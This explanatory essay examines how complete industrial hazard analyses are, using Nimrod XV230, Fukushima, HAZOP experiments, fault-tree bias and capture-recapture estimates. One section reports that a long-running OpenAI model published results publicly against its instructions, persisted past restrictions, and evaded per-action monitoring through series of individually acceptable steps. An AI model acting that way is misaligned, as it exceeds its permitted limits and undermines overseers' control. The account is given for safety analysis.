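The Danish team could explain its own omissions because its members had taken part in the analysis. Paul Baybutt, of the consultancy Primatech, gives a more general account in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (2003). Process hazard analysis is the type of study, often a HAZOP, that American regulations have required since 1992 for plants with highly hazardous chemicals. Baybutt lists ten reasons why a study may fail to identify an accident. He adds that even when a study does identify one, the team still has to recommend a change, managers have to agree to it, and somebody has to carry it out.

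Most of the ten reasons concern hazards that are absent from the list. The accident may lie outside the scope of the study, or involve a failure mechanism that nobody on the team has encountered or that scientists have not yet discovered. The team may also be tired, or may not understand a complicated control system and be reluctant to admit it. In two of the ten, the team dismisses the accident, either as not credible because the plant has run for years without one, or as not significant because an operator remembers a similar upset that did no harm. Baybutt gives the example of operators who get used to a temperature occasionally exceeding its limit, until one day it starts a runaway reaction.

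He also says that a team that finds a serious new hazard can discuss it at length, then move on to the next part of the plant feeling that it has done its job. Something similar seems to have happened with the Danish condenser. Taylor and colleagues thought that their work on a blockage elsewhere had drawn attention away from it.

Baybutt's point about combinations is the most worrying, because it suggests that a team may be worst at identifying the accidents that would do the most damage. Designers try to ensure that a major accident requires several failures at once. The more failures a sequence contains, the harder it is for a team to think of, and the more likely they are to dismiss it as not credible if they do.

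Baybutt gives no counts, so his list doesn't show how common each reason is. He also writes with lawsuits in mind, where a lawyer might argue that a company was negligent because its analysis missed the accident. He calls criticism of the team unfair unless there is evidence that the team performed badly. This view suits a consultant whose firm supports such studies, but his argument about hindsight is sound. After an accident, an investigator can pick out the one document that would have given the warning, but the team had many documents and no reason to prefer that one. Checklists don't solve this. Baybutt mentions one that is 46 pages long, and a team that applied it to every part of a plant would soon be too bored to think carefully.

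He later put more emphasis on poor work. Primatech's *Completeness of Scenario Identification in PHA* (2018) summarises one of his papers, which divides the obstacles to completeness into the technical limits of the methods, the behaviour of people in meetings, and poor quality control, including incompetent team members and a shortage of resources. According to the summary, studies "may be seriously deficient" because few people recognise these effects. Better management could reduce many of them, but it would not help with a failure mechanism nobody knows about.

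### Why accident reports give no percentage

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, is well placed to compare accidents with the analyses that preceded them. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) draws on its cases. Mark Kaszniak, who worked at the agency, argues that companies keep misapplying the methods, so that hazards remain "either undetected or unappreciated". An undetected hazard is missing from the list, while an unappreciated one may be listed with too low a rating. Kaszniak uses the investigations as examples, so they don't show how common these problems are.

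The available figures are weak. Tew and Bridges (2017), in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, claim that most analyses address less than 10 per cent of the hazards that arise during startup, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. This is an estimate by two consultants who propose their own method, and a percentage of all hazards can be calculated only if the total is known. It is still believable that analyses cover these operations poorly, because the Danish HAZOP was also at its worst where the state of the plant changes from step to step.

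Practitioners also use the word "miss" loosely. *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists ten common misses. They include failing to document fire scenarios, which may be a true omission, but also poor record-keeping and declining recommended actions for bad reasons. Counting these misses together would mix hazards that nobody identified with hazards that somebody identified and ignored.

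Sometimes the list that determines which plants need a hazard analysis is itself incomplete. In April 2013, an explosion at a fertiliser storage site in West, Texas, killed twelve volunteer firefighters, among others. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management*, the accident led to a recommendation to add fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate to the federal list of highly hazardous chemicals. A HAZOP can't identify hazards at a site where the rules don't require one and nobody chooses to do one.

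Even a careful count from accident reports would not measure how complete hazard lists are, because the share of accidents caused by unlisted hazards also depends on how well safeguards work against the listed ones. For example, a hypothetical plant might have 100 hazards, each of which would cause an accident once in 1,000 years without safeguards. If analysts find 95 of them and engineers make each of those accidents 100 times rarer, the 95 listed hazards together cause 0.00095 accidents a year and the five missing ones cause 0.005. About 84 per cent of accidents then come from unlisted hazards, although the list is 95 per cent complete. If the safeguards made the listed accidents only ten times rarer, the same list would give a share of about 34 per cent.

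If a high share of the hazards in accident reports were missing from the safety analyses, the analysts may have searched badly, or the engineers may have dealt well with the hazards the analysts found. When an analysis leads to a better valve that prevents an accident, no accident investigation records the hazard. Taylor and colleagues largely avoided this bias by counting hazards on a working plant instead of relying on accident reports.

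### Nimrod XV230

A single accident can still show in detail what became of a hazard. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, had led the official review of the accident.

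The manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it "missed the key dangers". A summary of his review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* adds that competent work would have identified the fire risks from the hot-air duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling, and that the aircraft would not have been lost.

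Other evidence suggests that the assessors considered the hazard and dismissed it, rather than leaving it out as this alone would suggest. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's project team, told the coroner that somebody had made a mistake in the hazard assessment, which could have identified the risk, according to a BBC report of the inquest copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The RAF's board of inquiry had also found an entry in the hazard log, H73, for the part of the aircraft where fuel pipes and hot-air pipes ran close together. The fleet was having about 40 fuel leaks a year, but the assessors had rated a leak there as "improbable", meaning that it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet.

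A reviewer could have corrected H73 by checking the maintenance records, without thinking of anything new. The hazard was listed but dismissed. The phrase "missed the key dangers" is a fair judgment of the safety case, but it is misleading about what the log contained.

Little can be learned from the case about how complete a hazard list can be when a team does its best, because, according to the review, BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified" when it handed over its work. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Baybutt makes the same point about plants with a long record of successful operation, but the consequences were much worse in the Nimrod's case.

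*Airworthiness delegation*, a web page critical of the review, objects to Haddon-Cave's description of the early to mid-1990s as a golden period of airworthiness, and accuses him of ignoring evidence and protecting a senior officer. If the criticism is correct, some of the blame belongs to an earlier period and to other people, but the entry in the hazard log would still have had the wrong rating.

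### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

The list of hazards for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant included tsunamis from the start, but the estimates of their height were too low. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained the plant's first licence in the 1960s on the basis of a 3.1-metre tsunami, the highest on record nearby. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake caused a tsunami that reached about 14 or 15 metres. The ground around Units 1 to 4 of the six-reactor plant is 10 metres above sea level. The water flooded emergency generators and electrical switchgear, cooling failed, and the cores of three reactors melted.

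TEPCO had also calculated a much higher figure. In 2002 a government earthquake research body had concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that the tsunami from such an earthquake could reach a maximum of 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further and did not order defences against a wave of that size. TEPCO reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

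The Japanese government and parliament each appointed an inquiry that examined this history. The parliamentary commission's 2012 report called the accident man-made. It found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all power. By that account, the hazard was listed and then in effect dismissed.

If the hazard is defined as the earthquake, it was missing from the list. The government's official assessments had treated sections of the trench as likely to break separately or in small groups, and they did not include a magnitude 9 earthquake in which so many broke together. Whether an inquiry finds an omission can therefore depend on how specifically it describes the hazard, since "a tsunami floods the site" was on the list but "a magnitude 9 earthquake floods the site" was not. The broader entry would have been enough for the plant's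 designers, because a watertight room protects a generator from flooding regardless of which earthquake caused it.

TEPCO maintained that the 15.7 metres was a trial calculation based on an unproven assumption. This is hard to judge in hindsight, because the calculation now stands out from the others in a way it may not have in 2008. Japanese courts acquitted the former executives of professional negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. In 2022 the same court had ruled that the state was not liable for damages, reasoning that a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have prevented the disaster. The parliamentary commission thought the earthquake might have damaged equipment in the first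 reactor before the water arrived, which would mean a second hazard that the tsunami analysis didn't cover. The government's inquiry found no good evidence of such damage.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

AI developers have a much shorter record, much of it self-reported. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had run its usual evaluations of the model's behavior beforehand, but staff then saw "novel failures" that the evaluations had not captured. For example, the model published some results on a public website after OpenAI had instructed it to post them only on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

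OpenAI explains that the old evaluations, designed for models that work for shorter periods, may miss what a model does over hours or days. Many of the safety controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would approve. The tests suited earlier models reasonably well, much as a checklist from earlier aircraft suits the next ordinary aircraft. Those models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying.

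Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, credited OpenAI for publishing the account but disputed that the behaviour was unexpected. He called it "the most classic alignment failure of all" and pointed out that writers on AI risk had long predicted that a capable system would pursue its task past the limits its users had set.

Both descriptions can be right, because a developer can have a hazard in its threat model and no test for it, or a test that stops after ten minutes. OpenAI's account concerns the evaluations. The hazard was absent if nobody at the company had written down that a persistent model might work around restrictions. It was dismissed if somebody had written it down but thought it unlikely for this model, and badly controlled if the company expected it but relied on tests that were too short. Mowshowitz's evidence makes absence less plausible, since the idea was easy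 to find in print. It does not rule absence out, because people can omit a hazard even when they know the facts behind it. The Danish engineers knew that liquids run downhill and still left height out of their worksheets.

OpenAI checked its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The replay is good evidence about the failures staff had already seen. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not explained how the new system would catch behaviour nobody had anticipated. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of evaluations can cover everything, and relies on limited, monitored use to reveal some of the rest.

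## Experiments and comparisons between teams, methods and reviewers

Accident reports can't show what share of the hazards a typical analysis misses, so some researchers have run experiments. They give the same system to several teams, or apply several methods to it, and compare the lists of hazards.

### Suokas's three measures

In the 1980s critics often accused safety analysis of leaving things out, but few people had tested whether it did. In his 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Jouko Suokas tested HAZOP and work safety analysis, which looks for hazards in the tasks people carry out. He had analysts study the same object independently of each other, then compared their findings with those of other methods and with accident records.

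Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, later proposed three measures for judging any such analysis:

- **Reliability** is the number of hazards that one analyst or team found, divided by the number that everyone in the experiment found.
- **Coverage** is the number that one method found, divided by the number that all the methods found. It counts only hazards within the method's search pattern, meaning those it is designed to look for.
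- **Validity** is the number of hazards in accident reports that the method found, divided by the number of hazards in those reports.

All three are forms of recall, the share of a reference list that an analyst or method finds. They differ in where the reference list comes from. Suppose two teams analyse the storage tank and each finds 12 hazards, 8 of them the same. Together they have found 16, so each has a reliability of 75 per cent. Then a third team finds 10 of those 16 and 4 new ones. The total is now 20, and the first team's reliability has dropped to 60 per cent although its list hasn't changed. If the first two teams had found the same 12 hazards, both would have scored 100 per cent until the third team found new ones. Teams that think alike therefore get high scores. A hazard they all miss for the same reason, called a shared omission, never enters the total.

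*Measuring Hazard Identification*, a study of two competing defence contractors by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, summarises what Suokas found for HAZOP. Coverage was 89 per cent and validity was 71 per cent. Reliability reached 100 per cent in only one of three experiments when he counted hazards alone. It fell as low as 50 per cent when he also included deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and determining factors (permanent features that make an accident more likely).

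So the range from 50 to 100 per cent depends partly on what Suokas counted. On the tank, "overflow" would be a hazard, "the sensor reads low" a deviation, and "the driver can't see the level display from the hose" a determining factor. Three teams can easily agree that the tank might overflow but disagree about how. The designer needs to know how, because adding a second sensor won't help if the valve jams.

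The 89 per cent figure depends on who decides what HAZOP is designed to find. In the Danish distillation unit, HAZOP found about 70 of the 200 hazards visible on the diagrams, and the analysis of operator errors found another 128. The Danish team could have defended ruling those 128 outside HAZOP's search pattern, because the operating procedures didn't exist yet. HAZOP would then have found about 70 of 72 hazards, or 97 per cent instead of 35.

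Measures of validity depend less on such decisions. HAZOP missed 29 per cent of the hazards in the accident reports, and each of those had already been involved in an accident. But accident reports are also incomplete because, as Caseley and colleagues point out, a system can reach the end of its life without its accidents having revealed every hazard.

The experiments also give some reason to doubt that experience protects against omissions. In one case, though only one, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. A plain count gives a trivial hazard the same weight as a serious one, so the analyst may have left out items that weren't worth listing. That explanation is less convincing in another case, where the analysts missed over 40 per cent of the hazards in one subsystem. Suokas, however, tried to judge how much the differences mattered by looking at how many remedies each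 method produced and at the accidents and days of absence involved.

He concluded that safety analysis yields much information useful for preventing accidents, but has obvious deficiencies. He attributed many of the omissions to the way both methods search, which is closer to a heuristic than to an algorithm that gives the same result whoever follows it. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017) reviewed thirty years of attempts to improve HAZOP and FMEA, and still counted the quality of human imagination among the main challenges.

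### Incidents at seven Finnish plants

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, then compared four methods against a larger set of events. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. For each incident, they asked whether the methods would have identified the factors that contributed to it. The methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (the method that did so well in Denmark) and the management oversight and risk tree, a large tree-shaped checklist that covers how an organisation is run.

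The methods would have identified 55 per cent of the contributors. The figure was 66 per cent for physical equipment, 49 per cent for human actions, and 33 per cent for management and information. The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors, and operators misjudging the state of the process. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management problems mainly in general terms. For example, an analysis might mention inadequate instructions without identifying the instruction that went wrong.

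The 55 per cent is probably too high. Suokas and Pyy read about each incident and judged whether a method would have identified its causes if someone had applied it to the whole plant, rather than running the analyses themselves. It is much easier to see that "other than" leads to the wrong liquid when you already know that the wrong liquid arrived. They also did not allow for a team being tired or in a hurry. But the incidents leave out hazards that engineers foresaw and prevented, which lowers the score. There is no good way to tell how far the two effects cancel out.

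The gap between equipment and management is more trustworthy than the overall figure, because hindsight would help with both. The gap also fits how the methods work. Drawings show pipes and valves, so the team will eventually consider them, but they don't show management problems, such as a night shift that has stopped reading the log.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The European Commission funded larger comparisons, in which teams from several countries carried out complete risk assessments of the same plant. An early exercise concerned an ammonia store with a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage. According to CORDIS, the Commission's research database, the aims were to compare methods, data and procedures and to find the sources of uncertainty. The consultancy Technica planned to analyse the plant twice with the same software, according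 to CORDIS, once quickly with the default settings and once with more manual work on the data. This was a sensible precaution, since two teams can get different results simply because one spent longer on the job.

A later exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and used a plant of the same description. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The seven teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and the British safety regulator. They received the same documents, visited the site once, and shared the answers to each other's questions. Each team then identified hazards in its own way. Some worked down from a major accident to its causes, some worked up from deviations and failures using HAZOP or similar methods, and some divided the plant into areas and used checklists or national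 standards to list possible releases.

The lists "differ substantially in detail", but every team identified the most important events. This is the most encouraging result in any of these studies, because the teams used such different methods. It still calls for caution, because the organisers judged the events' importance from the teams' own reports and so could not have counted an event that all seven teams had missed. They also excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors from the project, the area where Suokas and Pyy had found the methods weakest.

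The teams agreed much less about how often accidents would occur. Six of them estimated frequencies for a common set of accidents, and the highest and lowest estimates often differed by a factor of thousands. The organisers then had the teams recalculate using the same assumptions about details such as pipe length and the number of deliveries. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, calculated from Lauridsen and colleagues' published results and rounded.

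| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest, first round | Highest ÷ lowest, common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| a 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| a 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 7,000 | 40 |
| the refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
| a ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| a truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| a truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,000 |

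For the 10-inch pipe, almost all of the spread came from practical assumptions. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one had assumed that the pipe was used for only 20 hours a year, while others had assumed it was used all year. Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that the remaining spread was mostly a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. This is slightly optimistic, as the table shows. The spread for the truck's tank even grew, because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold between the rounds.

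### Where a missing cause shows up

It is hard to tell how much of this spread came from incomplete lists. Lauridsen and colleagues ruled out missing scenarios as the reason the teams' estimates of an accident's consequences differed, such as how far a cloud of ammonia would travel. They judged that every team had included all the scenarios that contributed to risk outside the plant. The teams disagreed about the physics instead. For ammonia spilling from a ship onto water, they assumed that between 8 and 60 per cent would evaporate, and their estimates of the distance at which it could still kill ranged from 185 to 3,100 metres.

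The comparison of frequencies could not measure missing accidents, because the organisers had given every team the same accidents to assess, taken from one team's list. The teams could still omit causes of those accidents, and the causes they included overlapped only partly. Lauridsen and colleagues considered it hardly possible in practice to separate the effect of missing events from the effect of using different models.

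The estimates for the truck's unloading arm show why. The team with the highest estimate had divided the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off by accident, a flange is defective, or somebody connects the flanges wrongly. It found published failure data only for the arm breaking. It had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. With the common assumptions, this team expected the accident about once in 480 years, 350 times as often as the next highest estimate. The remaining estimates differed only by a factor of 40.

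Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be. But a truck driving off while still connected is a believable accident, and a team that counts it should get a higher figure than one that counts only broken arms. The published data that the other teams used may already have included some of these accidents, so readers can't tell from the figures alone which team was closer to the truth. A missing cause shows up in a table of results only as a lower frequency, so analysts who drop the outlier because it disagrees with the majority may be dropping the only analysis that considered this kind of accident.

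Teams can also use the same name for different accidents, and a reviewer who compares only their lists will miss the difference. All the teams assessed a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank. Some assumed that the whole contents escaped at once, as if the tank had vanished. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one team assumed that 40 per cent of the roof failed.

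The six teams that calculated probabilities got very different figures but agreed fairly well about which accidents were the most and least likely. All six put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent failures would have to occur before an accident, and it put the same rupture among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers doesn't establish the risk unless somebody also judges how good they are. The ranking of hazards therefore depended on the approach each team had chosen before it looked at the plant.

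Most projects pay for only one analysis, so nobody sees how much different teams would disagree. Any error ranges the analysts supply are a poor guide to this. Lauridsen and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark exercise on systems reliability, the individual teams' ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

### Comparing methods

The ASSURANCE teams chose their own methods, so the exercise doesn't show whether people find more hazards with one method than with another. This is hard to test because the results also depend on who uses the method. If one team applies two methods in turn, it brings what it learned from the first to the second. If different teams apply them, one method may look better because its team was more skilled.

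Much of the interest is in STPA. In 2014 Ossi Teikari reviewed it for VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, alongside fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, with a focus on nuclear plant control systems. He described practical experience with STPA up to then as very positive, and reported that in some systems it found faults that the traditional methods had missed.

Items that STPA adds to earlier lists are evidence that those lists were incomplete. They are weaker evidence that STPA's lists are more complete, because analysts often apply a new method to a system that others have already analysed with an old one. Anything the new method adds counts in its favour, but a fair test would also count what the old method found and the new one missed.

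In *Comparing capability of scenario hazard identification methods*, Seligmann, Zhao and colleagues applied three methods to the start-up of a heat exchanger: FMEA, STPA and BLHAZID, a "blended" method that searches through both the functions and the components of a plant. They treated each accident scenario as a network of causes and calculated how much of it came from interactions between people, equipment and procedures, rather than counting the hazards each method found. They chose this measure because such interactions often contribute significantly to major accidents.

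The measure avoids some of the trouble with counting, since an analyst can't improve the score just by splitting one hazard into five. But a method could score well by describing rich interactions in the scenarios it finds and still miss a simple corroded pipe. Seligmann and colleagues use the heat exchanger to illustrate how to calculate the measure. They say that the results show initial promise and that further experiments should establish the measure's true value, so the example doesn't settle which method to prefer.

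An analyst can also score a study against an existing list. *Process Hazard Scenario Completeness as a Key Result Indicator* (Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes this for HAZOP studies of a three-phase separator, a vessel that separates oil, gas and water. The analyst compares the scenarios in a study with established catalogues such as API RP 14C, an American standard for safety systems on offshore platforms. The reference list then doesn't depend on who took part in the experiment, and a company can use the score without paying for a second analysis.

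Scoring a HAZOP team against a published standard seems useful for a separator, because the equipment is common and a team that overlooks something in the standard has probably done poor work. The score is less informative about unusual hazards, because a hazard that isn't in the standard doesn't affect the score, whether or not the team finds it.

### A car that will not start

The comparisons so far have involved people who search a system for hazards. A reviewer, by contrast, usually reads a finished analysis and judges whether it is good enough. The best-known experiment on whether readers notice omissions is a psychology study about a car.

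Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew a fault tree for the event "a car fails to start". The full tree had seven main branches: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People who saw this tree imagined 100 cases in which a car won't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Other people did the same with a pruned tree, which lacked three of the branches.

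A car with a faulty ignition system doesn't start whether or not the tree mentions ignition, so people with the pruned tree should have counted the removed causes under "all other problems". Among experienced mechanics, the share of "all other problems" rose only about half as much as it should have. Among people who weren't mechanics, it fell short by much more.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people with the full tree put 40 cases under the three branches in question and 10 under "all other problems". With the pruned tree, "all other problems" should get 50 cases. If it rises by only half of the missing 40, it gets 30, and the remaining 20 cases end up under the branches that the tree still shows. The battery and the fuel system then seem to cause more cases than they do. Someone who used these estimates to plan repairs would spend too much on them and too little on looking for other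 causes.

One can reasonably object to the word "should", because the standard in this experiment was what other people had estimated from the full tree, and those estimates may also have been wrong. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it in two pieces. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general theory, called support theory, on results of this kind. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. The full tree may therefore have made people overestimate the ignition system, just as the pruned tree made them underestimate it.

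This makes the size of the error uncertain, but that doesn't help the reviewer much, because the car was the same in both groups and only the drawing differed. A reader who judges the remaining risk from a drawing will get an answer that depends on what the analyst thought to draw.

Later researchers called the effect pruning bias and tried to explain it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

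- Under availability, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and causes that the tree doesn't show come to mind less easily.
- Under ambiguity, people aren't sure where a cause belongs, so they might put a loose battery cable under "battery" when the branch for the starting system is missing.
- Under credibility, people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

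To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was and, in a separate task, observed which causes people could think of. If reviewers miss omissions because of availability, they should write down the hazards they can think of before opening the hazard log. If ambiguity is responsible, clearer definitions of the categories would help. Credibility would be more awkward to deal with, because omissions would be harder to notice in a polished analysis from a respected company, and respected companies are the most likely to produce polished analyses.

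A later experiment supports the result for experts. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared people who knew more about the subject with people who knew less. Those who knew more were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust fully for the missing branches.

Safety reviewers might do better or worse than the people in these experiments. They usually know that finding gaps is part of their job, whereas the mechanics were only asked to divide up 100 cases. Reviewers can also take days and ask the analysts questions. But the mechanics had a branch marked "all other problems", which reminded them that the tree might not contain everything, and a hazard log seldom has such an entry. The mechanics were also dealing with a familiar machine, an ordinary car, while a reviewer of a new chemical process has much less experience to draw on.

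A checklist could make reviews more systematic. Rouhiainen (1990) developed one for assessing the quality of safety analyses and tested it by having several assessors judge the same analysis independently, though agreement between assessors has the same weakness as agreement between teams. The checklist evaluates how the analysts worked. It can reveal, for example, that nobody from the maintenance department attended the meetings, which is a good reason to suspect a gap.

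Fischhoff and colleagues could measure exactly how much was omitted because they had made the omission themselves. Researchers who compare real hazard lists have to use the teams' pooled findings as the total. If every entry is a genuine hazard, the pooled list can only underestimate the total, so a team's share of it is an upper limit on its share of all the hazards. A team with a reliability of 75 per cent has therefore missed at least a quarter of all the hazards and may have missed many more. Validity gives no such limit, because it is measured against accident reports, which are only a sample. The 71 per cent that Suokas found for HAZOP could be higher or lower than its true recall.

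## Estimating how many hazards remain unfound

Two teams' pooled list gives only a minimum for the total number of hazards, but the overlap between their separate lists suggests how many both teams missed. If the teams worked separately and found mostly the same hazards, there are probably few others, but there are probably many if their lists hardly overlap.

Biologists turned this idea into a way of counting animals. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln devised it again in 1930 for waterfowl. A biologist catches, marks and releases some animals, then later makes a second catch. The share of animals in the second catch that are marked roughly equals the share of the population caught the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, works in principle for any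 search by two or more people for a finite number of items.

For hazards, let N1 and N2 be the numbers that two teams find, N12 the number that both find, and N the unknown total. If the searches are independent, the second team should find the same share of the first team's hazards as it finds of all hazards:

N12 / N1 = N2 / N

N = N1 × N2 / N12

If two teams each find 12 hazards on the storage tank, and 8 of them are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 8 = 18. The teams have found 16 between them, so about two should remain. In the earlier version of this example, a third team then found four new hazards, which brings the total to 20, more than the estimate.

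### Two contractors and one defence project

Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to a British defence project in which two contractors were competing to provide equipment for a land vehicle. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard logs halfway through the assessment phase. A second auditor compared them at the end, without seeing the first auditor's results.

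| | Mid-point | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Shared | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Share found by Contractor 1 | 67% | 85% |
| Share found by Contractor 2 | 49% | 88% |

The contractors had apparently missed 11 or 12 hazards between them at the mid-point, and about one by the end. Caseley and colleagues found this very encouraging and suggest the search had matured. Drawing also on other projects, they think finding 85 or 86 per cent of the hazards early in a project may be a reasonable result.

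The two columns are hard to reconcile, because the estimated total at the end is smaller than the number of hazards the contractors had already found at the mid-point. The contractors may have changed their designs, or merged or withdrawn some entries. The second auditor may also have been more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard. Capture-recapture requires the population to stay the same between searches, but the entries in a hazard log change as it is revised.

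Caseley and colleagues also say the comparison of the two contractors can be trusted because both had the same requirements, similar techniques and similarly qualified staff, and spent almost the same time on three related tasks (344 and 350 hours). But these similarities weaken the case for independence, because similar teams that follow the same standard are likely to miss some of the same things.

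### Deciding when two hazards are the same

The formula uses the number of hazards that appear in both logs, so someone has to decide which entries describe the same hazard. This was easy when the wording was nearly identical, but matching "exposure to excessive noise" in one log with "high audible noise level" in the other took more judgment. The second entry could also cover noise that reveals a position to the enemy, which the first doesn't, so treating them as a match may hide a hazard that only one contractor identified.

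The hardest cases were entries that did not correspond one to one. Contractor 2 listed "human error", while Contractor 1 had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. An auditor could count this as one shared hazard, as three, or as one shared hazard and two that Contractor 2 missed.

A single case like this changes the estimate only slightly, but several together change it a lot. With the same work from the contractors, a stricter auditor who rejected five of the 22 matches at the mid-point would have estimated 87 hazards, with 26 still unfound, while a more lenient auditor who accepted five more matches would have estimated 55, with 4 unfound.

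A clear rule for matching would reduce this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a language model to group failures found in tests of AI systems by whether the same mitigation would deal with them. Under such a rule, "human error" would count as three hazards because they need different mitigations. For example, a training course doesn't improve a manual. The rule makes the count more useful to designers, but auditors can still disagree about what counts as the same mitigation.

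### Easy hazards and hard ones

Even with perfect matching, the derivation assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the first team found it. This is false if some hazards are easier to find than others, since the easy ones tend to end up on both lists and the hard ones on neither. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Caseley and colleagues give the example of one team that finds 30 hazards and another that finds 20, all of them on the first team's list. The formula gives a total of 30, so the first list would be complete. That may be right, or the second team may have done a cursory job and written down only the obvious hazards.

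Software engineers have studied the size of this error because they use the same formula to estimate how many defects inspectors have missed in a document. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections under 48 sets of conditions, 1,000 times each. Every document had 30 defects. In three of the sets, each inspector had a 72 per cent chance of finding an easy defect and an 8 per cent chance of finding a hard one. The table shows how the results changed as the share of hard defects grew.

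| Easy defects | Hard defects | Expected number found | Median estimate of the total | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 28 | 29 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 21 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 13 | 18 |

In all three cases, the formula gives an estimate of about one remaining defect. That estimate is nearly right in the first case but falsely reassuring in the third, where the inspectors have missed most of the defects.

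The error can also go the other way. If one team concentrates on electrical hazards and the other on mechanical ones, their lists will share very little and the estimate will be too high. If they share nothing, the formula divides by zero. A version that Chapman published in 1951 avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

N = (N1 + 1) × (N2 + 1) / (N12 + 1) − 1

El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's version for teams of two, but only for deciding whether to inspect a document again. A poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. For example, suppose inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, and their company requires them to find at least 57 per cent. If the formula puts the total at 24, they will think they have found 83 per cent when the true figure is 67, but the document passes either way.

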